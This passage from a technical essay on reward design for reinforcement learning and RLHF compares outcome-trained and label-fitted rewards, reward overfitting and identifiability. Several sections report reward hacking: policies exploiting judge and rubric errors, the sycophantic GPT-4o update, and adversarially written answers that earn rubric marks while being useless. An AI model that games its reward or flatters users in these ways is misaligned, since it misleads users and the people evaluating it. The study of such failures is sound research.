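| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of the eight settings. The average advantage was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons. These policies fell an average of 60 points from their peak rating by the end of training, compared with 130 for the others. The intervals cover uncertainty in the ratings but not how much the results would vary if Raychev and colleagues repeated the training.

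The comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies, because the judges were also trained differently. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate correct verdicts, and the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reference judge may also favor the stories that answer-only judges reward, because it is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, was also trained by imitation, and may share their biases.

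A small follow-up with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, was inconclusive. The Qwen model preferred the stories from answer-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges). In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. The reference judge rated these stories highly, but a human reader might soon tire of the repetition.

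Comparing different stages of the same reasoning judge removes the difference in training methods. The judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This is a single case and still relies on the reference judge, but it shows that a judge can become more accurate on fixed pairs and worse for training. Larger improvements in accuracy did help. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, training the answer-only judge raised the policy's best rating from 476 to 961.

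### Whether researchers measure accuracy on the wrong answers

A defender of label fitting can reply that most of these studies measured accuracy on answers that the policy would never write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a precise version of this argument. If no reward model in the available class is right everywhere, the best fit depends on which answers the designer most wants scored correctly. A model fitted to the starting policy's answers therefore stops being the best fit once the policy changes, even with unlimited labels. On this view, outcome training would be unnecessary, because designers could keep refitting the reward model to labels on the policy's current answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, or correct for the shift in some other way.

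Several of the results fit this explanation. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the model fitted only to UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Training with models of this kind worked poorly, and policies tended to exploit their errors. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on examples from the policy's training set predicted results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Their examples still came from an existing dataset, so the weak correlations they found don't rule out a stronger link with accuracy on the policy's own answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark designed for preferences that differ from person to person predicts how well trained policies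 perform on those preferences significantly better than other benchmarks do.

The explanation may also apply to the reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues measured these judges' accuracy only on human-written stories. They couldn't reliably match individual verdicts to the policies' stories, so they don't know which kind of judge was more accurate on those.

But fresh labels can't explain why the compressed version of ArmoRM trained so slowly, since it ranked the policy's own answers perfectly. They also can't explain why a fitted model did better than ArmoRM itself at first, or why the true rewards cause a delay in the example with 1, 0.8 and −1. In each case, the scores are in the right order, but the distances between them are unhelpful for the policy at that stage of training.

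Even a reward that stays accurate during training may not help much. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures a judge-based reward on all 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during training. The reward scored correct answers above wrong ones about 96% of the time, and the policy didn't learn to exploit it. But in 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so the reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. A different reward function would not solve this problem, because the answers within each of these groups are equally correct. The designer needs prompts that the policy gets right only some of the time.

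Slow training is a reason to consider outcome training, because a search that measures the trained policy would reject a reward that barely changes it. The covariance gradient described earlier would also widen the gap between a good and a bad answer that are both common. But these studies all compared rewards built in other ways, so none tested outcome training. There may also be simpler remedies, such as checking reward variance as well as accuracy before training. Razin and colleagues suggest fitting reward models with a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers, though they haven't tested whether this helps.

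Designers may also be able to predict the trained policy directly. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) does this by combining existing policies. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which implies that if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its best policy is a weighted combination of the policies trained on the old rewards. *PoEM* estimates the weights from a small set of scored answers and combines the policies as it generates text, without new training. For rewards of this kind, the prediction was often about as close to the trained policy as a second training run would be. For other rewards, a score calculated in advance indicates whether the existing policies are varied enough for a good prediction. If they aren't, the designer still has to train a policy to find out what policy the reward produces.

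## Do rewards chosen by results hold up with another learner or another judge?

A search that keeps the reward whose trained policy scores highest on a measure, U, has tested that reward with only one learner and in certain environments. The reward may work badly with other learners or in other environments, which is called reward overfitting. Separately, U may be a poor measure of what the designer wants, and then the policy is bad even with the same learner. Testing the reward with more learners can reveal overfitting, but it can't reveal a fault in U if the designer scores every trial by U.

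### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues define overfitting by comparing two rewards. Let D be all the learning contexts a designer cares about, and D₁ the few that the designer has tried. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

average of U(π(r₁)) over D₁ > average of U(π(r₂)) over D₁, but

average of U(π(r₁)) over D < average of U(π(r₂)) over D.

For example, r₁ might score 100 with the algorithm used in the search but average only 40 over ten algorithms, while r₂ scores 90 with the search algorithm and averages 80 over the ten. The definition depends on D, so a designer who will never use another learner has no reason to prefer r₂.

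Booth and colleagues measured how common this is in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. A reward again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They gave each number one of nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded rewards that obviously make it best to stay at the water and drink, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learning on each one ten times, for 2,000 episodes, and counted the steps on which the learner wasn't hungry. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience moves the learner's estimates) and repeated the experiment.

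Training neural networks takes longer, so the comparison of algorithms covered only 107 rewards, which experts had written in a study described below. The algorithms were Q-learning, a neural-network version of it called DDQN, and two policy gradient methods, PPO and A2C.

If rewards worked equally well everywhere, their ranking would be the same in every setting. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of rewards ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs ranked in the same order, assuming no ties.

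| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 | 46% to 57% |

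A reward that worked better than another in one setting therefore had little more than a 50% chance of working better in a different setting.

The results for the discount factor mix two effects, because changing it can also change which policy is best under the same reward. One of the rewards gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.1 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 and 0.5 for the two sated states. With this reward, learners averaged about 99,000 sated steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 10,000 at 0.5. At 0.5, a meal five steps away counts for only 3% of its value. Drinking then leads to several steps at −0.1 with almost no discounted reward from eating to offset them, so the learner earns more discounted reward by staying thirsty at −0.05.

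The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so the weak correlation across learning rates is better evidence that a reward has to suit the learning process. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each score is an average of only ten runs. But Booth and colleagues trained agents 1,000 more times with each of the rewards that showed the largest differences, and found that those differences were real.

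A top reward can still transfer well even when the correlation over thousands of rewards, many of them bad, is low. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward for that setting scored about 98,000. The best reward for a discount factor of 0.5 scored only about 60,000 at 0.99, but the second-best scored about 93,000.

The literal reward, which gives 1 when the learner is sated and 0 otherwise, was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. Singh and colleagues had found that a literal reward did very poorly with their Q-learning agent, which did better with distorted rewards.

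### What happened when experts designed the rewards

Designers also search for reward functions by hand. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 22 had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function. To see how this goes wrong, the researchers gave 30 people, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. All had experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and those who trained the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus.

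All but one of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the literal reward. Of the 30, 16 (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least some layouts its best policy was worse than the best policy under the literal reward. Most of these mistakes appeared only when food and water were in opposite corners. When they were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid.

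One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for sated but thirsty, and 1 for sated and not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Like 83% of the participants, this person judged how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. Only 30% mentioned accumulation. These rewards specify the wrong task, so they would fail even with a perfect learner.

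Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their reward. These 22 had all tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. The researchers trained new agents on every reward each expert had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted the final choice as overfit if an earlier attempt beat it by 20,000 sated steps with at least one algorithm. One expert's earlier reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the final one scored 1,031.

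It is easier to count as overfitting under that test than under the formal definition. A lead of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode, and an expert with three earlier rewards had nine chances to fail. The test also ignores the algorithm the expert had used, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better in that setting. An expert who made a bad last choice would count as having overfitted. The figure is good evidence that hand-picked rewards are often not the best ones for other algorithms, but weaker evidence that overfitting is the reason.

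Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should define two rewards, one to specify the problem and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers can then compare algorithms using the first reward.

### New seeds, new tasks, new models

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, so two runs with the same algorithm and settings can still differ. LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, used one seed for every training run in its search. The researchers then retrained each chosen reward with that seed and with four new ones. In a cabinet-opening task, a robot arm trained with the rewards from ten searches kept the drawer open an average of 36% of the time with the original seed and 15% with the new ones. A simulated four-legged robot averaged a speed of 6.27 with the original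 seed and 5.30 with the new ones.

The researchers suggest that the rewards may have overfitted the single seed used in the search, but the evidence is weak. Results varied so much between searches that the differences could be due to chance, and EUREKA, an earlier system that also searched with one seed, showed no consistent drop. They also point out that overfitting does no harm if the designer wants only the policy, because the search has already produced a good one.

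The results of Cheng and colleagues are more encouraging. Their search more than doubled the success rate on types of household task that were not used in the search or the training. They also tested the reward formula in a fresh training run, with more data than the search runs and two and a half times as many passes through it, and averaged the results over four seeds. This is good evidence that a reward chosen by results can generalise to new tasks, new seeds and longer training.

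But Cheng and colleagues' final policy started from the same base model as the policies in the search and learned by the same algorithm. They mention searching with a small model and using the reward to train a large one, which would make the search take much less compute, but they haven't evaluated this. The judge also stayed the same, since U was the share of tasks completed in both the search and the final test. Because they varied the tasks but not the learner, their results don't conflict with those of Booth and colleagues, who tested different learners on the same game.

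A designer can also replace the reward during training instead of looking for one that lasts. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a system that re-evaluates its reward every N policy updates. It diagnoses problems from the current policy's answers, proposes several replacement rewards, and compares their effects before selecting one. Each reward only needs to suit the next stage of training, so it matters less if it wouldn't suit another learner. However, the designer can't reuse the reward and, as with changing checklists, needs a fixed measure of progress.

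### Why the winner looks better than it is

The highest score in a search over many rewards also tends to be too high, even when the learner never changes, because random noise can raise a reward's score. Suppose 128 rewards are equally good, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point. The highest score is, on average, about 2.6 points above the true value. With 8 rewards the expected inflation is 1.4 points, and with 1,000 it is 3.2.

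Because all the rewards in this case are equally good, choosing the winner does no harm, but trusting its score can do harm. Suppose a label-fitted reward is truly one point better than all 128, and the designer trains one policy on it and scores that policy. The highest score among the 128 will still beat that policy's score more than nine times in ten.

If the rewards differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, the winner scores about 3.7 points above the average reward, and half of that lead is luck. Averaging each reward's score over four independent runs halves the standard deviation of the noise but quadruples the compute needed for the search.

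In their algorithm comparison, Booth and colleagues looked for the reward whose results differed most between two algorithms. They found one that scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but it shrank by almost half in these runs, which had not been used to choose the reward.

The usual remedy is to test the winner again on data that played no part in choosing it. The new score is right on average, because luck in the old test doesn't carry over. Cheng and colleagues trained a new policy with the winning formula and tested it on unused tasks, so their reported gains don't include the inflation. The inflation was probably small anyway, because the final choice was among the eight formulas of the last round, not all 128, and the scores varied little by chance. The writer happened to produce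 one formula three times in the same round, and the policies scored 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%, which suggests noise of about one point.

A fresh test set leaves several other problems in place:

- It corrects the winner's score but not the choice. A better reward may have lost through bad luck, and the new test says nothing about the losers.
- If the designer tests the same trained policy again, the new score removes luck with the test questions but not luck in the training run. Only a new training run can remove that.
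- If the designer goes back and picks another reward because of the new result, the test set has become part of the search.
- A new score from the same learner says nothing about other learners, and a new score from the same judge repeats the judge's mistakes.

### How a fault in the measure reaches the policy

The last of these is the hardest to fix, because noise averages out and a judge's consistent preference for the wrong thing does not. Let G(y) be the true value of an answer y, and suppose the judge's score is U(y) = G(y) + e(y), where e is a consistent error. When the designer and the learner have the same KL penalty, the ideal reward is U plus a constant for each prompt. So it is

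r(y) = G(y) + e(y) + a constant,

and the entire error ends up in the reward. Training then makes the overrated answers more common.

Suppose an honest answer is worth 2 and a flattering answer is worth 0, but the judge scores them 2 and 3. The reference model flatters 10% of the time, and the learner's penalty has weight β = 1. The designer can evaluate the policy using a penalty with the same weight or a smaller one, β′.

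| | Flattering answers | Average score from the judge | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Ideal reward for β′ = 1 | 23% | 2.23 | 1.54 |
| Ideal reward for β′ = 0.1 | 99.96% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The judge's score rises in each row as the true value falls. A more thorough search would only find this reward more reliably. In Baker's model of incentives, a stronger bonus on a distorted measure likewise leads people to put more effort into raising that measure.

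A fault in one of the signals that make up the reward is less serious than a fault in U. Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of one of the signals available to their formula writer on maths problems, so that it penalised correct formatting. The writer learned to give the signal a negative weight, which made it useful again. The final policy answered 77.8% of questions correctly, compared with 79.2% with the original signals and 75.8% with a reward for correct answers alone. The search could repair the mistake because U still measured correct answers, but it had no higher measure it could use to repair U itself.

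Fitting a reward to labels doesn't protect against flattery if the labellers like it too, but the designer can still check the finished policy with a separate evaluation. In outcome training, the search has already optimised that evaluation, so a high score is no longer independent evidence that the policy is good, and the designer needs another measure that the search never used.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that faults of this kind become more dangerous as the learner becomes more capable. They consider objectives that depend only on the outcome, and compare two cases. The first is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes, such as a robot with random settings, which will probably fall over. The second is a highly capable agent that pursues an objective unrelated to those wishes. It could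 rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result could be far worse than the robot's. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two cases.

They prove that under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this type leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to specify a safe one. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 30,000 comparisons supply at most 30,000 bits. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

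The argument applies to reward models fitted to human choices as much as to handwritten objectives, so it doesn't favour label fitting over outcome training. It also assumes that the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences imply. An outcome-trained reward does, because the search tested it in that environment. The result therefore applies more directly to U, the objective that the search and the learner together optimise, than to the reward itself. How much it matters in practice depends on how closely real tasks meet its conditions, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of learners exploiting a faulty reward have been harmless.

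### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented case of a faulty measure comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

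OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data, which OpenAI thought might have contributed.

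Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the finished model generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results, despite the testers' impressions.

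This process had the same structure as an automated search over rewards. OpenAI changed the reward, trained a policy and kept the change because the policy did well on the chosen measures. The thumbs ratings and the A/B tests both recorded whether users liked the model in the short term, so behaviour that the new signal encouraged was likely to do well in the tests. More A/B tests of the same kind would have measured short-term approval more precisely, but that was the wrong quantity to measure. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but they came from a source that the training had not used.

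OpenAI afterwards said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good, and would add evaluations for sycophancy. These changes close this gap in U, but OpenAI knew to make them only because the failure had revealed the gap.

### Attacking a reward before training on it

Some faults in a reward are easier to find in advance. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write their own training tasks and a rubric for scoring the answers. A policy may learn to exploit such a rubric, for instance by naming every expected topic without giving any of the facts. The method tries to find these exploits before training starts.

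1. A language model, the adversary, reads the task and the rubric and writes an answer that earns as many marks as possible while being as useless as possible.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both, on a scale where full marks are 1. The rubric passes if the honest answer is ahead by at least 0.20.
4. If the rubric fails, the model proposes new criteria. The method keeps a criterion only if it favours the honest answer over the exploit.
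5. The adversary attacks the new version. After at most two repairs, the task goes into the training set, even if the adversary can still win.

Nearly 99% of the task-rubric pairs failed at step 3, and a looser margin would have made little difference. In one training run, 2,796 tasks failed and went through repair, and the honest answer had been ahead by any margin on only 0.1% of them. But the adversary can read the rubric and the honest writer can't, which gives the adversary an advantage even against a sensible rubric. A policy in training can't read the rubric either and has to discover exploits from its scores, so it may not find one even though the failure rate shows that one nearly always exists.

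One task was about stroke prevention in an 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric gave credit to an answer that used the standard risk score but counted one point for the patient's age instead of two. The rubric also allowed a reduced drug dose without justification. After the repair added criteria for both, the policy's average reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

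Dai and colleagues trained Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and tested them on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by doctors. Scores are out of 100 and include a deduction for long answers.

| Training | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| Generated tasks and rubrics, never improved | 42.4 | 39.2 |
| Instructions for writing them improve during training, but no adversary | 50.6 | – |
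| Full method | 53.3 | 51.6 |

The full method beat training on unimproved rubrics by 10.9 points with the 9B model and 12.4 with the 27B model. Part of both gains comes from rewriting the instructions for generating tasks and rubrics, using feedback on what the policy gets wrong. With the 9B model, this rewriting alone accounts for 8.2 of the 10.9 points, and the attacks and repairs add the other 2.7. The 9B model's gain was by far the largest on writing tasks such as discharge summaries, where an answer can easily have the right form without the right content. The 27B model gained almost as much on research questions as on writing.

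The same GPT model scored answers in training and in the main evaluation, so the policies might have learned to produce answers that suit that judge in particular. When another GPT model graded all the answers again, the order and the margins held. Training also did not use the doctors' rubrics. The 27B model, trained only on medical tasks, improved by 6.6 points on a set of financial and legal tasks, compared with 1.2 points after training on unimproved rubrics. This is better evidence that a reward holds up under another measure than most studies of outcome training provide, though both judges came from the same company.

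The repairs left most rubrics exploitable. They reduced the exploit's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but only 22% of the repaired rubrics passed the original test with its margin of 0.20. In a third of the 12,147 exploits that Dai and colleagues found during training, the answer contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Another 29% exploited loose wording, and in 14% the rubric itself was wrong or out of date. An adversary that shares the rubric writer's false beliefs would have trouble finding these errors in the rubric.

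The method falls between label fitting and outcome training. It evaluates a reward by the behaviour that reward is likely to produce, but it predicts the behaviour from a few written answers instead of training a policy on each candidate, so it can test thousands of rubrics. But it finds only exploits that the adversary produces, and it doesn't show whether a policy will learn quickly from a sound rubric.

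*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cycle of attack and repair but defines a successful attack more strictly. The answer has to earn full marks, and a separate judge has to confirm that it has a serious defect. For example, a rubric that checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France gave full marks to one that also placed Paris in Asia. Over nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics picked the preferred answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy was 71.7% without the written answers and 72.8% without the aim of exploiting the rubric. Yang and colleagues then trained three models on the repaired rubrics and got the best results in 13 of 15 settings, so looking for bad behaviour in advance improved the trained policies as well as ranking accuracy.

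### Whether people judge policies better than answers

The case for outcome training is stronger if people can judge a finished policy more reliably than single answers or steps. In Hungry-Thirsty they clearly can, since anyone can count how often the learner has eaten, but more than half of the experts failed to turn that aim into four reward values. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues, 18 already evaluated rewards by watching the learner after training, and 7 had seen it exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

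Some faults also show up only across many answers. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of one policy's stories began with the same line, which a person reading a single story couldn't notice. Similarly, one reassuring answer may be kind even if it comes from a sycophantic model that reassures everyone about everything.

For a general-purpose language model, though, people can observe only a sample of the policy's answers, which can easily miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a tester who reads 100 answers has a 90% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones. When people compare single answers instead, a designer can at least choose difficult cases for them in advance.

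An apparent judgement of a policy, such as its win rate in votes against another model, is often a sum of judgements of single answers or conversations. Adding up many votes reduces noise but keeps any bias the voters share. A/B tests can measure longer-term effects, such as whether people are better off after a month of using the model, but such a test takes a month for each policy.

People's judgements are also hard to use as U in a search because they require so many comparisons. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. Each new policy needs its own, so a search over 128 policies takes 320,000. Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 to fit a reward for backflips. In practice, designers replace the people with a program or a language model, so the quality of the search depends on an approximation of human judgement.

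People's judgements of policies are therefore most useful where success is easy to see and the search can measure it automatically, as in games, robotics and tasks with a checkable result. For open-ended answers, it is better to have people examine the few policies that a search has already selected. They should look for problems that U doesn't cover, and the designer should be willing to reject even the best-scoring policy based on their judgement.

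## Can human preferences still be read from a reward chosen by results?

A regulator may receive only the reward function a company uses to train its model, and a designer may inherit a reward without the measure U that guided the search for it. Both then have to infer what people want from the scores. Hidden shaping makes this difficult, because any scores the search changed to help a learner look exactly like scores that reflect preferences.

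### Predicting fresh choices

One way to test how well a reward function records human preferences is to use it alone to predict how people will choose between new pairs of answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person will choose one over the other. The predictions get the order right if people usually choose the higher-scoring answer, and the strength right if the probabilities also match how often they choose it. The average of −log P over the choices, where P is the probability predicted for the answer chosen, measures both, and is what label fitting minimises. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.69.

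The table compares three rewards from the discussion of the covariance gradient, using the earlier example of three answers worth 3 (A), 2 (B) and 0 (C). We assume people choose between the answers as Bradley-Terry predicts from those values.

| Reward | A over B | B over C | A over C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true values, U | 73% | 88% | 95% | 0.38 |
| 10 × U, the ideal reward when the outer penalty is ten times weaker | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2.17 |
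| The reward after one covariance step | 62% | 45% | 57% | 0.65 |

The second reward ranks every pair correctly but does far worse than a coin toss, because it assigns near-certainty to choices that people often make the other way. A few new labels would be enough to correct it, since the only problem is that its scores are ten times too large. The third reward does slightly better than a coin toss, but rescaling its scores cannot put B back above C.

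People disagree with one another, so a fair standard for a reward chosen by results is how well a reward fitted to labels predicts the same choices. The InstructGPT reward models predicted about 70% of new labellers' choices. Cheng and colleagues tested the policies that their outcome-trained formulas produced, but not whether the formulas predict anyone's choices. The repaired rubrics in *Rubric Armor* did predict preferences better than the originals, but the repairs corrected mistakes about which answers were good rather than compensating for a learner's weaknesses.

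### Why good behaviour leaves the reward open

Even if the search worked and the trained policy is excellent, this is little help to someone trying to read human preferences from the reward, because many rewards produce the same policy. A learner making a single choice between A, B and C chooses A whether their rewards are 3, 2 and 0; 3, 0 and 2; or 3, 2.99 and −1,000.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much can be learned about a reward function from different kinds of evidence. None of them fully determines the reward function, even with unlimited data.

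| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal policy | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| A policy that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, by a known formula | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | The scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order |
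| Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about preferences than error-free ones. If people always chose A over B and B over C, we couldn't tell which gap in score was larger. If they chose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the second gap would be twice the first. This works only if the noise follows the formula exactly and people judge the same pairs many times. The last row also assumes comparisons between stretches of different lengths, including empty ones, which give the scores a zero point.

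A search that selects rewards by results has weaker evidence of human preferences than any of these comparisons provide. It evaluates a reward r only by U(π(r)), the score of the policy trained on r. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. Two rewards that train the same policy therefore get the same score, however many candidates the search tries. A limited learner may learn different policies from the two, but the search then picks the reward that works better for that learner, which need not be the one that describes what people want.

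Even a reward that ranks every policy correctly can mislead a reader. Imagine a robot whose throws land in the bin half the time and on the floor half the time, whatever it does. A reward of 10 for the bin and 0 for the floor makes a throw worth 5 on average. So does a reward of 0 for the bin and 10 for the floor, and in this environment the two rank all policies identically. If the robot then learns to control its throws, the second reward teaches it to aim for the floor. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the evidence leaves this kind of change open, the inferred reward could take any value in a new environment for actions that now have different effects. (This depends on letting the reward vary with the result of an action, as it does here.)

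### What EPIC and STARC can remove

Some hidden shaping is removable. Gleave and colleagues' distance between reward functions, described earlier, is called EPIC, and it first puts each reward into a standard form without potential-based shaping. If a reward depends only on the move from state s to state s′, the standard form is

R(s, s′) − m(s) + γ · m(s′) − γ · M,

where m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, taken over all possible next states, and M is the average over all moves. Raising a state's potential makes leaving it less rewarding and entering it more rewarding, and the two averages cancel exactly those changes. Here is the calculation for two states, X and Y, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at Y.

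| Move | Original reward | With shaping | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.275 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

Gleave and colleagues then calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and define the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also lists shifts by a constant among the differences that do not affect the distance.

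The averages include moves that may never happen in the environment. Gleave and colleagues included them deliberately because they might be possible in other environments. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a fitted reward outside its training data, where its values can be inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's real transitions instead. One of their standard forms is

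average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s),

where V is the expected return under some fixed policy. This is the policy's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. Because the formula averages over next states, it removes the difference between the robot's two rewards as well as shaping. After adjusting for scale, the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same way. It also limits the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward from both above and below, which EPIC fails to do under the definition of loss used in *STARC*. The price is that the designer has to know how the environment works.

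Neither method can remove a correction that changes the ranking of policies. For example, the standard form keeps the bonus for entering state M that helped the one-step planner and misled the full planner. It should keep the bonus, because a designer who really wanted the learner to visit M would write the same reward, and the reward function doesn't record why someone added it.

For single answers, the only shaping that leaves the ranking of answers unchanged is a constant added for each prompt, so the EPIC calculation reduces to the correlation between two sets of scores. In the example with A, B and C, the reward after one covariance step is at a distance of 0.54 from U, if all three answers count equally. Only someone who already has U can use this distance to tell that something is wrong. The distance between U and 10 × U is 0, even though 10 × U badly overstates the strength of people's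 preferences.

### Helpful errors as false entries

The helpful error that Shang and colleagues describe, scoring a mediocre answer −1 instead of 0.8, misrepresents human preferences. Suppose people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the true rewards, which are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for bad ones. They then prefer the mediocre answer to a bad one 86% of the time, but the altered scores imply 50%. The altered scores also imply that people choose the best answer over the mediocre one 88% of the time, instead of 55%.

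To correct the mediocre answer's score, which was set too low, a reader would need to know the starting policy, because the error helps when that answer starts out more common than the best one. If the policy already gave the best answer most of the time, the same search would not favor lowering the score. A reader who knew this could be suspicious of low scores for common answers, but a common answer can also be bad.

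Shang and colleagues' harmless errors, in the scores of answers below the policy's average, also make it harder to read human preferences from the reward. Suppose the average is 2, a useless answer is worth 1 and a dangerous one is worth −50. If their scores were swapped, training would still make both answers rarer, so choosing a reward by its results does little to ensure that they are in the right order. Yet a regulator might care about the difference between these two answers more than any other. Fitting the reward to labels would correct the order as soon as somebody compared them.

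### A reward that changes with the learner

In these examples, a single reward contains some false entries. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method in which the reward changes during training and no version of it specifies the task. A teacher knows the task's true reward and a good policy for it. In each round, the teacher gives the learner a new reward designed to improve its current policy as much as possible. This reward is limited to a fixed range, with high values for actions better than the learner's current average and low values for the others.

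Devidze proves that this works quickly for a learner that looks only at the immediate reward and chooses at random among the highest-scoring actions. Suppose there is one state with four actions, and rewards can range from −1 to 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worth | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Reward in round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward in round 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward in round 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

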